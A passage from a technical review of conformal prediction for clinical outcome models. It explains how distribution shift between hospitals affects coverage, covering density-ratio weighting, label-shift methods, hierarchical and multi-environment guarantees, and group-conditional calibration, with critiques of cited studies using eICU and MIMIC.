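| Death | 16 | 63% | 5% | 1.31 labels | 1.64 labels |
| Phenotypes | 7 | 78% | 27% | 4.85 labels | 6.81 labels |
| Remaining stay | 15 | 60% | 10% | 7.9 days | 34.0 days |

For death and length of stay, the unweighted method fell 1 to 30 percentage points short of the target coverage. Weighting also improved coverage within ethnic groups. For death, five of six groups reached the target with weighting, compared with one without it. For length of stay, the groups remained below the target.

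Wider intervals raise coverage whatever caused it to fall, so the fact that a correction designed for covariate shift removed most of the failures doesn't establish Tuwani and Beam's conclusion that covariate shift is the main difference between these hospitals. If concept shift alone had cut coverage to 73 percent, as in the earlier example with normally distributed errors, making the intervals 4.3 times as wide, as weighting did here for length of stay, would still raise it to almost 100 percent.

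The low failure rates suggest that the weighted intervals were too wide. If the weights had corrected the shift exactly, coverage for length of stay would have varied around 90 percent and fallen slightly below it in nearly half of the evaluations. It fell below 90 percent in only 10 percent of them, so coverage was probably well above the target for many pairs. Three quarters of the ICU stays in this group lasted less than three days, so an interval of 34 days is of little use for planning.

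The hospitals' patients also seem to have overlapped little. A random forest trained to identify which of two hospitals a patient's record came from had a mean AUROC of 0.94. Suppose that the logarithm of the density ratio is normally distributed at both hospitals with the same standard deviation s. Then the best possible classifier has an AUROC of Φ(s/√2), and the effective sample size is the number of held-out patients multiplied by e^(−s²). The table applies these formulas to 300 held-out patients, about as many as the smallest hospitals in the length-of-stay task could provide.

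| AUROC for telling the hospitals apart | Effective share of held-out patients | Effective number out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 88% | 264 |
| 0.70 | 58% | 173 |
| 0.80 | 24% | 73 |
| 0.90 | 3.7% | 11 |
| 0.94 | 0.8% | 2 |

An ordinary conformal interval needs at least nine held-out patients to be finite at 90 percent coverage. With an effective sample size of two, correctly weighted intervals would often be infinite. The reported average of 34 days is finite, perhaps because the estimated weights were less extreme than the true ones or because the analysis capped the intervals. Real density ratios may not be normally distributed, so the table is only a rough guide.

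Some differences between the hospitals may be unrelated to the model's errors, as in the earlier example of laboratories that report different numbers of decimal places. Weighting by such differences reduces the effective sample size without improving coverage.

Since eICU contains the outcomes at every hospital, researchers could test this conclusion. They could group patients by the classifier's estimated probability that they came from the target hospital. If those probabilities are accurate, source and target patients in the same group have the same mix of profiles. Under pure covariate shift, the model's errors in each group would have the same distribution at both hospitals, so a clear difference would be evidence of concept shift. But at an AUROC of 0.94, few groups would contain many patients from both hospitals, so the test could cover only a small part of the population.

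A simpler comparison would show whether the weights do more than widen the intervals. Researchers could shuffle the weights at random among the held-out patients, which keeps the effective sample size but makes a patient's weight unrelated to their profile. They could also widen the unweighted intervals to match the average width of the weighted ones. If either version reached 90 percent coverage as often as the real weights did, the improvement would be little evidence that the weights had corrected for covariate shift.

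### Two other medical tests

Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, found no benefit from weighting in electroencephalograms (EEGs), which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Weighted and unweighted prediction sets had similar coverage at every target level, both in a dataset with six types of EEG event and in one with normal and abnormal recordings. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating density ratios when each recording has many features. They estimated the density of each group of recordings separately, which works especially badly with many features.

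When the test patients were different people from the calibration patients, every method fell well short of its target on the six-type dataset. The unweighted sets also fell short when Chatterjee and colleagues divided all the recordings at random, covering only 53 percent against an 80 percent target. Distribution shift can't explain that result, because the ordinary guarantee should hold under a random split. Until someone explains it, the study is weak evidence about weighting in general.

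Weighting looks better in a breast cancer study. In *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Survival Analysis under Covariate Shift*, Shin, Lee and Kang (2025) predicted the time until recurrence or death. They trained and calibrated their model on 1,546 patients from Rotterdam and tested it on 686 from a German study. Weighting raised coverage from 83.6 to 93.3 percent, against a target of 90 percent, while the average interval grew by only 16 percent, from 142 to 165 months.

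The density ratio was easier to estimate here because there were only seven variables. But Shin and colleagues could check coverage only for patients whose recurrence or death was recorded, about 44 percent of the German group. Overlap was also incomplete, because 12 percent of the German patients had a grade 1 tumor, the least aggressive kind, and none of the Rotterdam patients did. Reweighting the Rotterdam patients therefore cannot show how large the model's errors are for grade 1 tumors.

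### Making the weights more stable

One way to avoid extreme weights is to use fewer variables. Tibshirani and colleagues describe two hospitals that differ in their proportions of men and women. Within each sex, patients' other characteristics have the same distribution at both hospitals. The density ratio then depends only on sex, so the target hospital needs to share only its overall proportions of men and women. You and colleagues include a similar method in their comparisons for ICU mortality, with weights that depend only on whether one chosen measurement, such as urine output, is missing. This method needs two weights, which are easy to estimate, but they correct only for a change in how often that measurement is missing.

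Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, keep all the variables but cap the weights. They choose the weights that make the source patients as similar as possible to the target patients, averaged over a large family of functions of the record, instead of training a classifier. They prove an upper bound on the coverage error, with one term for the remaining mismatch and another proportional to 1/√(effective sample size). Extreme weights can reduce the mismatch but increase the second term. The theorem is more useful for understanding this trade-off than for calculating coverage, because at 90 percent confidence the second term alone is about 6 percentage points with an effective sample size of 10,000 and 61 points with 100.

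A second version of their method gives no prediction set for target cases that are too unlike the source data, so its coverage claim applies only to the remaining cases. In tests on predicting the properties of molecules, Laghuvarapu and colleagues reduced the gap between actual and target coverage by more than half compared with existing methods. Telling a doctor that the model has no basis for a prediction could be more useful than giving an interval from zero days to infinity. But the patients without a prediction might often be the unusual ones for whom the doctor most wants help.

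### A second chance to get the correction right

*Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) adds a second model, which predicts the probability that a patient's error is below any given threshold. Analysts can train this model on source patients because, under covariate shift, the relationship between record and error is the same at the target.

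For each possible threshold, the method estimates coverage among target patients by averaging the second model's predictions for them. It then corrects this estimate by adding the weighted average difference between actual and predicted coverage among source patients, whose errors are known. It chooses the smallest threshold with an estimated coverage of at least 90 percent.

Coverage is correct in large samples if either the density ratio or the second model is correct, a property called double robustness. When both are somewhat wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors. For example, with equal numbers of source and target patients, typical errors of 0.2 in the density ratio and 0.05 in the second model's probabilities change coverage by at most about 2 percentage points, apart from sampling error. The method still requires pure covariate shift. It also requires overlap,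 because the second model can only extrapolate for kinds of patients that never occur at the source.

Yang and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better without further assumptions. Suppose the outcome is continuous, the density ratio is unknown, and an analyst wants guaranteed 90 percent coverage from a limited number of patients, whatever the true distributions. Then almost any length of stay, even 300 days, must fall inside the interval at least 90 percent of the time. If the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the interval's average width must be infinite. Weighted intervals of useful width therefore have only approximate coverage when the analyst must estimate the density ratio.

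### When the outcome rate changes

Under label shift, the weights depend on the outcome instead of the record. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) weights each held-out patient by how common that patient's outcome is at the target relative to the source. The new patient's outcome is unknown, so the method tries each possible outcome in turn, using that outcome's weight.

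Reweighting by outcome requires only two weights when the outcome is death, and analysts can estimate them without outcomes from the target. Suppose a model flags 80 percent of the patients who die at the source and 10 percent of those who survive. If it flags 24 percent of all patients at the target, the mortality π there must satisfy 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.24, which gives 20 percent. If mortality at the source is 12 percent, deaths get a weight of 0.20/0.12 = 1.67 and survivors a weight of 0.80/0.88 = 0.91. The effective sample size is 94 percent of the original, because the weights are moderate and don't depend on the number of variables in the record.

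As with covariate shift, the guarantee is exact if the true weights are known, but holds only in the limit of large samples if the weights are estimated. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on wine-quality data, changing the shares of three quality classes from 10, 40 and 50 percent to 40, 50 and 10 percent. Ordinary prediction sets included the true class for too few wines. Estimated weights corrected most of this shortfall, though not quite as well as the true weights.

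They also consider setting a separate threshold for each outcome, which keeps the right coverage under any label shift and requires no weights. Separate thresholds also provide a check on the label shift assumption. The earlier study of how septic patients' illness progressed used them, yet coverage in eICU was too high for patients who died and too low for those who recovered, so label shift can't be the only difference between the databases.

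Yi, Tang and Wang (2025), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Regression under Target Shift*, extend the approach to numerical outcomes, where the weight is a curve instead of two numbers. They choose the curve that makes the reweighted source records match the target records. They prove that coverage falls below the intended level by at most half the average absolute error in the weights.

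In simulations without any outcomes from the target, the method's intervals covered 89.6 to 93.5 percent of outcomes, close to the intended 90 percent. Intervals set at the source covered only 78 to 81 percent when outcomes were higher at the target. When outcomes at the target were both higher and less spread out, the source intervals covered 95 to 99.5 percent and were wider than necessary. In one such case, the method cut the average width from 4.5 to 1.8, although part of the gain came from a better nonconformity score.

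Yi and colleagues also predicted a 0-to-24 organ-failure score for patients in MIMIC-III. The target group was patients insured by Medicaid or Medicare, and the source group was everyone else. Across five racial groups, their intervals had coverage of 89.2 to 91.5 percent, compared with 83.3 to 88.7 percent for intervals set on the source group alone. Average widths were similar, at about 7 to 8 points. Because the analysis used some outcomes from the target group and all the patients came from one Boston hospital, it doesn't show that the method works without local outcomes or between hospitals.

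### Preparing for the worst case

Another approach is to make intervals wide enough for any shift up to a chosen size. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) does this for every target distribution within a given f-divergence of the source. An f-divergence, such as the total variation distance, measures how different two distributions are. Unlike weighting, this method also covers concept shift, provided the total shift is within the limit.

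If the total variation distance between the two hospitals' score distributions is at most 5 percentage points, coverage can't fall by more than 5 points, so a hospital that wants 90 percent coverage can set the threshold for 95 percent at the source. With normally distributed errors, this makes the intervals 19 percent wider. Allowing for 8 points makes them 41 percent wider, and allowing for 10 points or more makes them infinite. The intervals widen more for lengths of stay, where a few errors are very large. With the 19 errors from the example, allowing for 5 points raises the threshold from 6.2 to 13.5 days.

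The method has to allow for the most harmful shift of a given size, even if the real one is milder. In the earlier example, errors were 1.5 times as spread out at the target, which gave a total variation distance of 19 points. Intervals 1.5 times as wide would have been enough for that shift, but no finite interval keeps its coverage under every shift that large.

The analyst also has to choose the limit on the shift. Cauchois and colleagues provide ways to estimate how much shift to expect, but records from the target alone can't show how far its outcomes have shifted. Past results from several hospitals are a better guide.

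### Why records alone cannot reveal concept shift

Suppose a model gives many patients a 10 percent risk of death and the prediction set {survives}. If 10 percent of them die at the target hospital, the sets cover 90 percent. If 20 percent die because the hospital has fewer nurses at night, the sets cover only 80 percent. The first-day records can be the same in both cases, so any method that uses only those records will produce the same sets. It can have the right coverage in both cases only if it makes the sets large enough for the worse one.

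Comparing two hospitals' records can show that their patients differ, but not that patients with the same record have the same risk at both. Yang and colleagues note that this assumption of equal risk cannot be tested without some additional condition. You and colleagues make a similar point about missing measurements. The new hospital's records show how often a measurement is missing there, but not whether the model makes larger errors for the patients who lack it.

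Patient records can sometimes rule out label shift. Under label shift, the target's records must be a mixture, in some proportion, of the source's records for patients who died and patients who survived. If no proportion fits, the assumption is wrong. But a good fit doesn't prove label shift, because a covariate shift toward sicker patients can produce similar records. The two kinds of shift lead to different weights, and an analyst needs outcomes from the target hospital to choose between them.

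## What can data from many hospitals promise about the next one?

Outcomes from many hospitals can show how much the risks of similar patients usually differ between hospitals, and so how wide an interval must be to allow for concept shift at a new one. The new hospital's records alone can't reveal that shift. A random-effects meta-analysis gives an interval for a model's calibration at a new hospital, but assumes that calibration is normally distributed across hospitals. Hierarchical conformal prediction gives intervals for patients' outcomes without that assumption.

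### Hospitals as the random draws

Ordinary conformal prediction requires the held-out patients and the new patient to be exchangeable. They are not if the held-out patients come from ten hospitals and the new patient from an eleventh, because a model's errors at one hospital tend to be alike. The model may underestimate the length of nearly every stay at a hospital that is slow to discharge people. Thousands of patients from ten hospitals provide very precise information about those ten, but they are still a sample of only ten hospitals.

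The alternative assumption is hierarchical exchangeability, as Lee and colleagues define it. Reordering the hospitals, including the new one, or the patients within any hospital would not change the joint distribution of the data. This holds, for example, if hospitals are drawn at random from a large population and patients are then drawn at random within each. The hospitals may differ in any way, even by concept shift, as long as nothing sets the new one apart in advance.

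*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) develops conformal methods for such data. Dunn and colleagues mostly had in mind people with repeated measurements, but the mathematics also applies to hospitals with many patients. Their simplest method picks one held-out patient at random from each hospital and applies the ordinary conformal rule to the prediction errors for those patients. Each hospital, including the new one, then contributes one patient, so the errors are exchangeable and the usual coverage proof applies. But the method ignores most of the data, and another random pick could give a noticeably different interval.

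Pooling, another method from Dunn and colleagues, uses every held-out patient. For each threshold, it calculates the share of errors below the threshold at each hospital and averages these shares across hospitals. It then uses the threshold at which the average reaches 90 percent. They proved that pooling's coverage approaches the target as the number of hospitals grows, but gave no guarantee for a limited number of hospitals.

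Hierarchical conformal prediction, which Lee and colleagues introduced, adds that guarantee. It requires K held-out hospitals that took no part in training the model, and it weights their patients' errors as follows:

- Each hospital gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its patients.
- The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinite error, which stands in for the new hospital.

The threshold q is the smallest value for which the errors up to q have a total weight of at least 90 percent. With 19 hospitals, each hospital has a weight of 5 percent, divided equally among its held-out patients. Each patient therefore has a weight of 0.1 percent at a hospital with 50 held-out patients and 0.001 percent at one with 5,000.

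To see why this works, suppose we know the errors at all K + 1 hospitals but not which one is new. Each hospital is equally likely to be the new one, and each of its patients is equally likely to be the new patient. The new patient's error therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being below the threshold computed by weighting all K + 1 hospitals equally. In practice, we don't know the errors at the new hospital, but treating them as infinite can only raise the threshold.

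### Why it takes nine hospitals

The finite errors have a total weight of K/(K + 1), where K is the number of hospitals. A 90 percent interval can be finite only if this weight is at least 0.9, so K must be at least 9. With eight hospitals, the weight is only 88.9 percent, so every 90 percent interval is infinite even if each hospital has a million patients. A finite 95 percent interval requires at least 19 hospitals, and a finite 99 percent interval requires at least 99. Ordinary conformal prediction has the same minimums, but they apply to the number of patients instead of hospitals.

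Nine hospitals are enough for a finite interval but not a useful one, because q is then the largest error among all their patients. A single patient who stayed for a year would set the interval width for every patient. With more hospitals, q is a less extreme error. The table shows this for a 90 percent target, along with Lee and colleagues' upper limit on coverage. If no two errors are equal, that limit is 2/(K + 1) above the target.

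| Held-out hospitals | Percentile of held-out errors that sets the width | Upper limit on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | None (infinite interval) | 100% |
| 9 | 100th (the largest error) | 100% |
| 10 | 99th | 100% |
| 20 | 94.5th | 99.5% |
| 50 | 91.8th | 93.9% |
| 100 | 90.9th | 92.0% |

MIMIC-IV covers one hospital, so it can't support such an interval. eICU can, but only if analysts set aside enough hospitals. You et al. divided 82 eICU hospitals among four tasks and used roughly eight of them to set the thresholds. With eight hospitals, the hierarchical method would have given every patient both labels. You et al. used other conformal rules instead, and note that their comparisons between hospitals have no hierarchical guarantee.

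Analysts with data from only a few hospitals can pool the data and accept a weaker coverage guarantee. Lee and colleagues showed that pooling is the same as the hierarchical method with a slightly lower target, and that its coverage with K hospitals is at least 0.9 − 0.9/(K + 1). This minimum is 72 percent with four hospitals, 81 percent with nine and 88 percent with 50.

They also compared the methods on simulated groups, with a coverage target of 80 percent:

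| Method | Coverage, 10 held-out groups | Width, 10 groups | Coverage, 50 held-out groups | Width, 50 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One observation per group | 81.8% | 4.82 | 80.5% | 3.85 |
| Pooling | 76.6% | 4.36 | 79.5% | 3.69 |
| Hierarchical conformal | 85.5% | 5.42 | 81.3% | 3.84 |

With 10 groups, pooling gives coverage below the target, while the hierarchical method gives coverage above it. With 50 groups, the methods perform about the same on average, although using one observation per group still gives more variable results.

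### An average over possible hospitals

The guarantee is 90 percent coverage on average over the hospitals that could come next and over the draw of the held-out hospitals. Coverage at a particular hospital can be lower.

Suppose a model's errors in predicting length of stay are normally distributed around zero. Their standard deviation is 2 days at 90 percent of hospitals and 6 days at the other 10 percent, where patients often wait for nursing home places. With many held-out hospitals, the hierarchical method gives intervals that extend about 3.9 days on each side of the prediction. These cover 95 percent of patients at the first group of hospitals and 48 percent at the second. The average is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 48, or about 90 percent, so the guarantee holds.

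However, a hospital that adopts the intervals is either ordinary or unusual, and it will stay that way for all its patients. If it is unusual, about half of its intervals will miss the true outcome, and the staff can't tell from the guarantee that this is happening.

### Good coverage at most hospitals

*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter target. The intervals should cover at least 90 percent of patients at the new hospital, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of hospitals. If δ is 5 percent, coverage may fall below 90 percent at only about one new hospital in 20.

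For each of m held-out hospitals, their split conformal method finds the threshold that gives 90 percent coverage at that hospital. It sorts these thresholds from smallest to largest and uses the one with rank (1 − δ)(m + 1), rounded up. The interval is finite only if this rank is no larger than m, which requires at least 9 held-out hospitals if δ is 10 percent and 19 if it is 5 percent. The proof is the ordinary conformal proof with hospitals in place of patients.

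In the length-of-stay example, an ordinary hospital needs a threshold of 3.3 days and an unusual one needs 9.9. The choice of target makes a large difference:

| Target | Interval | Coverage, ordinary hospitals | Coverage, unusual hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on average over hospitals | ± 3.9 days | 95% | 48% |
| 90% coverage at 80% of hospitals | ± 3.3 days | 90% | 42% |
| 90% coverage at 95% of hospitals | ± 9.9 days | Almost 100% | 90% |

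Making the intervals reliable for unusual hospitals makes them three times as wide as ordinary hospitals need. A guarantee that has to hold for only 80 percent of hospitals gives narrower intervals than one that holds on average across hospitals, because the method can ignore the unusual hospitals altogether.

Duchi and colleagues saw the same drawback in real data. They predicted dopamine concentrations from the currents in 15 electrodes, treating each electrode as a separate environment and using five of them to build the intervals. With so few, the method returned the entire possible range, from 0 to 2,000 nanomolar, unless they raised δ to about a third. They had more environments in a second test, on photographs from 219 wildlife cameras, where they used 50 cameras to build the prediction sets. Coverage reached the intended level in both tests, but the sets were especially large when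 δ was small.

Duchi and colleagues shortened the intervals in both datasets, and kept the guarantee, by using a few outcomes from the new environment. They took 20 or 30 labeled cases from each environment, including the new one, and used the 95th percentile of the errors as a measure of how difficult that environment was. They divided the other errors by this measure, set a threshold for the scaled errors, and multiplied that threshold by the new environment's measure. In the hospital example, ordinary hospitals would get much narrower intervals than unusual ones. Scaling helped little when the coverage target was close to 100 percent. The measure is also noisy, because the conformal 95th percentile of 20 or 30 errors is the largest one.

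Without further assumptions, no method can do much better. Duchi and colleagues show that it is essentially impossible to guarantee coverage for each particular hospital, rather than just for most of them.

Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, consider a patient who comes from one of several known hospitals, but nobody knows which. Their method builds a prediction set from each hospital's data, then combines the sets, keeping every outcome that appears in at least one. The combined set has guaranteed coverage at each hospital that supplied data and for any mixture of their patients.

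If all the hospitals use the same nonconformity score, this amounts to using the largest of their thresholds, so the hospital with the most unpredictable patients determines the width for everyone. Yang and Jin train a score to make the combined sets smaller, and in their experiments these sets were often nearly as small as those from a single source. But the guarantee doesn't extend to a new hospital unless its patients are a mixture of the source hospitals' patients. Coverage could be much lower at a hospital where the same kinds of patients stay longer than at any of the sources.

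### A few outcomes from the new hospital

The hierarchical method can't use outcomes from the new hospital, even if 20 of its patients have already gone home. An analyst can't simply add them to the held-out data, because the new hospital would then have 20 patients for a different reason than the other hospitals have theirs, and the hospitals would no longer be exchangeable. In August 2026, Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, published a way around this:

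1. Choose at random another hospital with more than 20 patients. Remove it from the held-out data, and treat the new hospital as if it will have the same total number of patients.
2. Use 10 of the 20 known outcomes to move the model's predictions toward the new hospital's average. Do the same with 10 patients at every held-out hospital.
3. Give each hospital, including the new one, the same total weight. At the new hospital, the other 10 known patients have their actual errors, and only the patients still to come have infinite errors.

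Coverage is again at least 90 percent on average over hospitals. Mallick and colleagues used census survey data to test the method on the incomes of full-time workers in California who had immigrated since 2000. They treated 212 local areas as the groups and, in each of 1,000 trials, drew 20 areas as the reference data and one as the new area.

| Known outcomes from the new area | Coverage (target 90%) | Average width |
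|---|---|---|
| None (hierarchical conformal) | 98.3% | $531,000 |
| 5 | 97.0% | $316,000 |
| 10 | 96.3% | $248,000 |
| 15 | 95.0% | $201,000 |
| 20 | 93.8% | $175,000 |

Twenty outcomes made the intervals 67 percent narrower. Split conformal prediction on the new area alone needed half of the outcomes for training, so it gave infinite intervals with fewer than 20. With 20, its intervals had an average width of $211,000.

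Part of this gain arises because the original method performed poorly with only 20 reference areas. Only about 10 were left to set the threshold, so the method used the 99th percentile of the errors. It would do better with the 200 hospitals in eICU, and a few local outcomes would then improve it less.

Most ICUs also have far more than 20 patients. If the hospital chosen in the first step has 500, about 98 percent of the new hospital's weight still goes to infinite errors, so the known errors barely affect the threshold. Any gain would have to come from adjusting the predictions. Most of the improvement in the simulations of Mallick and colleagues came from that adjustment, with 20 outcomes reducing the average width from 34.2 to 13.6 with it and only to 26.7 without it. But their simulated groups had very different average outcomes, and the adjustment corrects for such differences.

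The method also assumes that a hospital's size is unrelated to its patients' outcomes, which the original method does not require. This is doubtful in intensive care, because large hospitals often take the most complicated cases. An analyst could remove differences in size by keeping the same number of randomly chosen patients, such as 30, from every reference hospital. This would also give more weight to the new hospital's own errors, but most of the data would go unused. Mallick and colleagues did not test the method on hospitals.

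### Borrowing from similar hospitals

If the predictions are for a single hospital, data from similar hospitals should count for more than data from very different ones. *Multi-Source Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for a target hospital where outcomes are known for only some patients.

The target first estimates a threshold r₀ from its own known outcomes. Each source hospital k then provides another estimate, rₖ, after density-ratio weighting has made its patients resemble the target's. The final threshold is a weighted average of all these estimates. The weights come from an optimization that favors sources whose data help to estimate the target's threshold and adds a penalty proportional to

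wₖ × (r₀ − rₖ)²,

where wₖ is the weight of source k. Suppose the target's own estimate is 12 days and three sources suggest 11.5, 13 and 25 days. The squared differences are 0.25, 1 and 169, so the third source will get almost no weight unless the penalty is very mild.

Unlike density-ratio weighting alone, this protects against concept shift, because a source with different risks will usually produce a different threshold. But it only works if r₀ is reasonably accurate. With 15 known outcomes at the target, an estimate of 12 days could easily be wrong by several days, and the method might then favor the wrong sources.

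Hospitals can keep their patient records private by sharing only summary statistics, which are enough to estimate the density ratios and combine the thresholds. But the coverage guarantee is weaker than in ordinary conformal prediction. It holds only in large samples, and only if every source hospital given any weight has the same relationship between records and outcomes as the target hospital. It also requires that patients with missing outcomes resemble patients with the same records whose outcomes are known.

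Liu and colleagues simulated five sites with 3,000 patients each and large differences in both patient mix and risk. Their method's intervals had the right coverage and were narrower than those from the target's data alone. Pooling all the data as if the sites were alike, with the absolute error as the score, gave intervals five times as wide on average.

They then applied the method to length of stay after the Norwood procedure, an operation for children born with severe heart defects. The data covered 3,457 operations in the United States from 2016 to 2022. The median stay was 40 days and the longest was 183. The records were missing 752 stays. For one patient in the Midwest, the 50 percent interval ran from 24 to 40 days. For another in the South, the 80 percent interval was more than 30 days narrower than one based only on data from the South.

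These are individual examples, and the main text does not report how often the intervals contained the actual stay. The "sites" were four regions of the country, not hospitals. Simple pooling gave intervals similar to those from the new method, so the regions may not have differed enough to test whether the new method can detect an unsuitable source.

Differences between sites also cause problems for other federated methods, which combine results from several sites without pooling their records. *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (2026) found that methods that did not correct for these differences missed their coverage targets, while versions tailored to each site came close. *Federated Conditional Conformal Prediction via Generative Models* (2025) used MIMIC-IV, eICU and two other hospitals as sites and reported average coverage close to the target.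 Results like these mainly concern hospitals that contribute data, so we learn little from them about a hospital that has not joined.

### Thousands of hospitals, but no new ones

A January 2026 study by Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues covers stays at 3,793 American hospitals, far more than any ICU database, with an average of 16 admissions per hospital. Its model consists of three random forests. The first predicts length of stay from the patient's data, the second corrects for differences between hospitals, and the third for differences between four regions.

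With a 95 percent target, the conformal intervals covered between 93.5 and 95.6 percent of stays in every category of hospital size, ownership, location and region. Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues conclude that their approach works across diverse hospitals without being adjusted at each site.

But their design doesn't test that claim for a new hospital. They split the admissions so that each part had a similar mix of short and long stays, and they don't describe keeping all of a hospital's patients in the same part. Most hospitals in the test data probably also had patients in the training data, which would have helped the second forest learn how those hospitals differ from others. They call their conformal step pooling, after the method of Dunn and colleagues, but their algorithm gives equal weight to each patient rather than to each hospital. They acknowledge that it has no finite-sample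 guarantee for patients grouped by hospital.

These data would easily allow a proper test. If researchers set aside 1,000 hospitals to set the thresholds and 1,000 more for testing, the hierarchical method would use the 95.1st percentile of the errors for a 95 percent target, so the guarantee would barely widen the intervals.

### Are the eICU hospitals a fair sample?

Every guarantee about the next hospital assumes that it comes from the same population as the held-out hospitals. A hospital about to join eICU's telehealth service in 2015 would fit this assumption well.

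The assumption is harder to defend for most other hospitals. Hospitals that pay for remote monitoring may have fewer specialists on site at night, or belong to large groups that can afford it. The remote staff may also change how patients are treated, so a model could make different errors at hospitals without them. Restricting the data to hospitals with at least 500 records, as You et al. did, also removes the smallest units.

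Hospitals in the same health system often share staff, software and treatment protocols. If 100 held-out hospitals belonged to only 12 systems, they would provide only 12 examples of a system. Predicting for a hospital from a new system would then be much like predicting for a new patient from a new hospital, and a valid 90 percent interval would have to use nearly the largest error. Because eICU identifies hospitals only by number, researchers can't easily group them by system.

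They can test part of the assumption by setting the threshold on hospitals in three US regions and measuring coverage at each hospital in the fourth. If average coverage is well below 90 percent, the hospitals are not exchangeable across regions, and we have little reason to expect better results in another country. Good coverage would be encouraging, but all the hospitals in the test would still use the same telehealth service.

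The public databases from Boston, Bern and Amsterdam provide only three hospitals outside the program. Suppose intervals set on eICU covered only half of the patients in Bern. The Bern hospital might not belong to the same population as the eICU hospitals, or it might be one of the badly covered hospitals that an average guarantee allows. Distinguishing these explanations would take outcomes from dozens of hospitals outside the program.

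## Which patients can be left uncovered when average coverage is on target?

A hospital's prediction intervals can meet their coverage target overall and still miss the true outcome for almost every patient in one group. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose 95 percent intervals are never right for patients under 25. Higher coverage among older patients keeps the average on target. The differences that Tuwani and Beam found between ethnic groups in eICU are a milder case. These failures don't require a distribution shift, so they can also happen at the source hospital.

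### Why no method can cover every patient profile

Ideally, coverage would be at least 90 percent for every patient profile x:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 0.9 for every x.

Vovk, building on work by Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee 90 percent coverage for every patient profile without assumptions when profiles almost never repeat. As with individual risks, the proof compares two populations that can't be distinguished from the data. Suppose patients with one very rare profile stay about five days in the first population and always 300 days in the second. A method with this guarantee must include 300 days in its interval at least 90 percent of the time in the second population, so it must do the same in the first. The same argument applies to any other number of days, so the average width of the interval has to be infinite.

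For a yes-or-no outcome, each label must be in the prediction set at least 90 percent of the time. At least 80 percent of patients therefore have both labels in their set, however accurate the model is.

Barber and colleagues asked whether it would help to require 90 percent coverage only in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, instead of for every patient profile. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99 percent coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell within a single tenth of the patients, the intervals would still cover 90 percent of that group. With normally distributed errors, these intervals would be 57 percent wider than ordinary 90 percent intervals, and for lengths of stay the increase would usually be larger.

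They proved that no method can do essentially better, because "every group" includes groups nobody would think of. If no two patients share a profile, then a list of profiles can define a group made up of exactly the tenth of patients whose stays were most unusual for people like them. The method has to cover 90 percent of that group too, but it can't identify the members in advance, so it must give everyone an interval wide enough for the most unusual stays.

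A useful guarantee is possible if the hospital names the groups beforehand and the collection of groups isn't too flexible for the amount of data. For example, if the groups are neighborhoods of similar patients, a useful guarantee is again impossible once each record has more than twice as many variables as there are patients.

### Separate thresholds for chosen groups

Group-wise calibration, also called Mondrian calibration, applies the ordinary conformal rule separately within each group. A hospital might sort its held-out patients into medical and surgical groups, find a threshold q for each, and apply the threshold for each new patient's group. Coverage is then at least 90 percent in both groups if held-out and new patients are exchangeable within each. Vovk argues for separate calibration on the grounds that both men and women can object to a stated error rate of 5 percent if the method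 is wrong for 10 percent of men and no women.

The guarantee requires more data, because each group needs enough held-out patients. With ten groups of 100 held-out patients each and a 90 percent target, there is about a 43 percent chance that at least one group's coverage will be below 85 percent.

Group-wise calibration worked poorly for small groups in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's disease progression. It under-covered 71 percent of the high-risk subgroups, compared with 44 percent for a single threshold. In one rare subgroup, the band shrank to a fifth of its usual width and missed the outcomes. Chance alone should leave no more than about half of the subgroups below target, so something else probably contributed. The data contain repeated visits by the same people, which may be part of the cause because they are not exchangeable with visits by new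 people.

*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) used MIMIC-IV to compare several methods that aim for even coverage across sensitive groups. Several improved coverage in those groups, but often by giving much larger prediction sets. Methods that set a threshold from each patient's nearest neighbors also gave unstable results across random splits of the data. The paper proposes learning a few typical error patterns and treating each patient as a mixture of them, so that prediction sets for patients in small groups can use information from other patients. This method improved subgroup coverage in the paper's tests, but it guarantees only average coverage across all patients.

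### Overlapping groups and shifts chosen in advance

Ordinary group-wise calibration puts each patient in exactly one group. A hospital that cares about sex, four age bands and five diagnoses would need 40 groups to separate every combination, and some would be nearly empty. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, let the groups overlap. Their threshold is a function of the patient's data, such as

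q(x) = b₀ + b₁ × (medical patient) + b₂ × (over 75),

where each bracket is 1 if the description fits and 0 if it does not. A medical patient over 75 belongs to both groups and gets both adjustments.

Gibbs and colleagues fit b₀, b₁ and b₂ by quantile regression on the nonconformity scores. For 90 percent coverage, the penalty per unit of distance is 0.9 for each score above its threshold and 0.1 for each score below. Raising b₁ slightly therefore lowers the penalty by 0.9 per unit for every medical patient above the threshold and raises it by 0.1 per unit for every one below. These changes balance when 10 percent of medical patients are above the threshold, so the best fit covers 90 percent of them. The same holds for patients over 75 and for all patients together.

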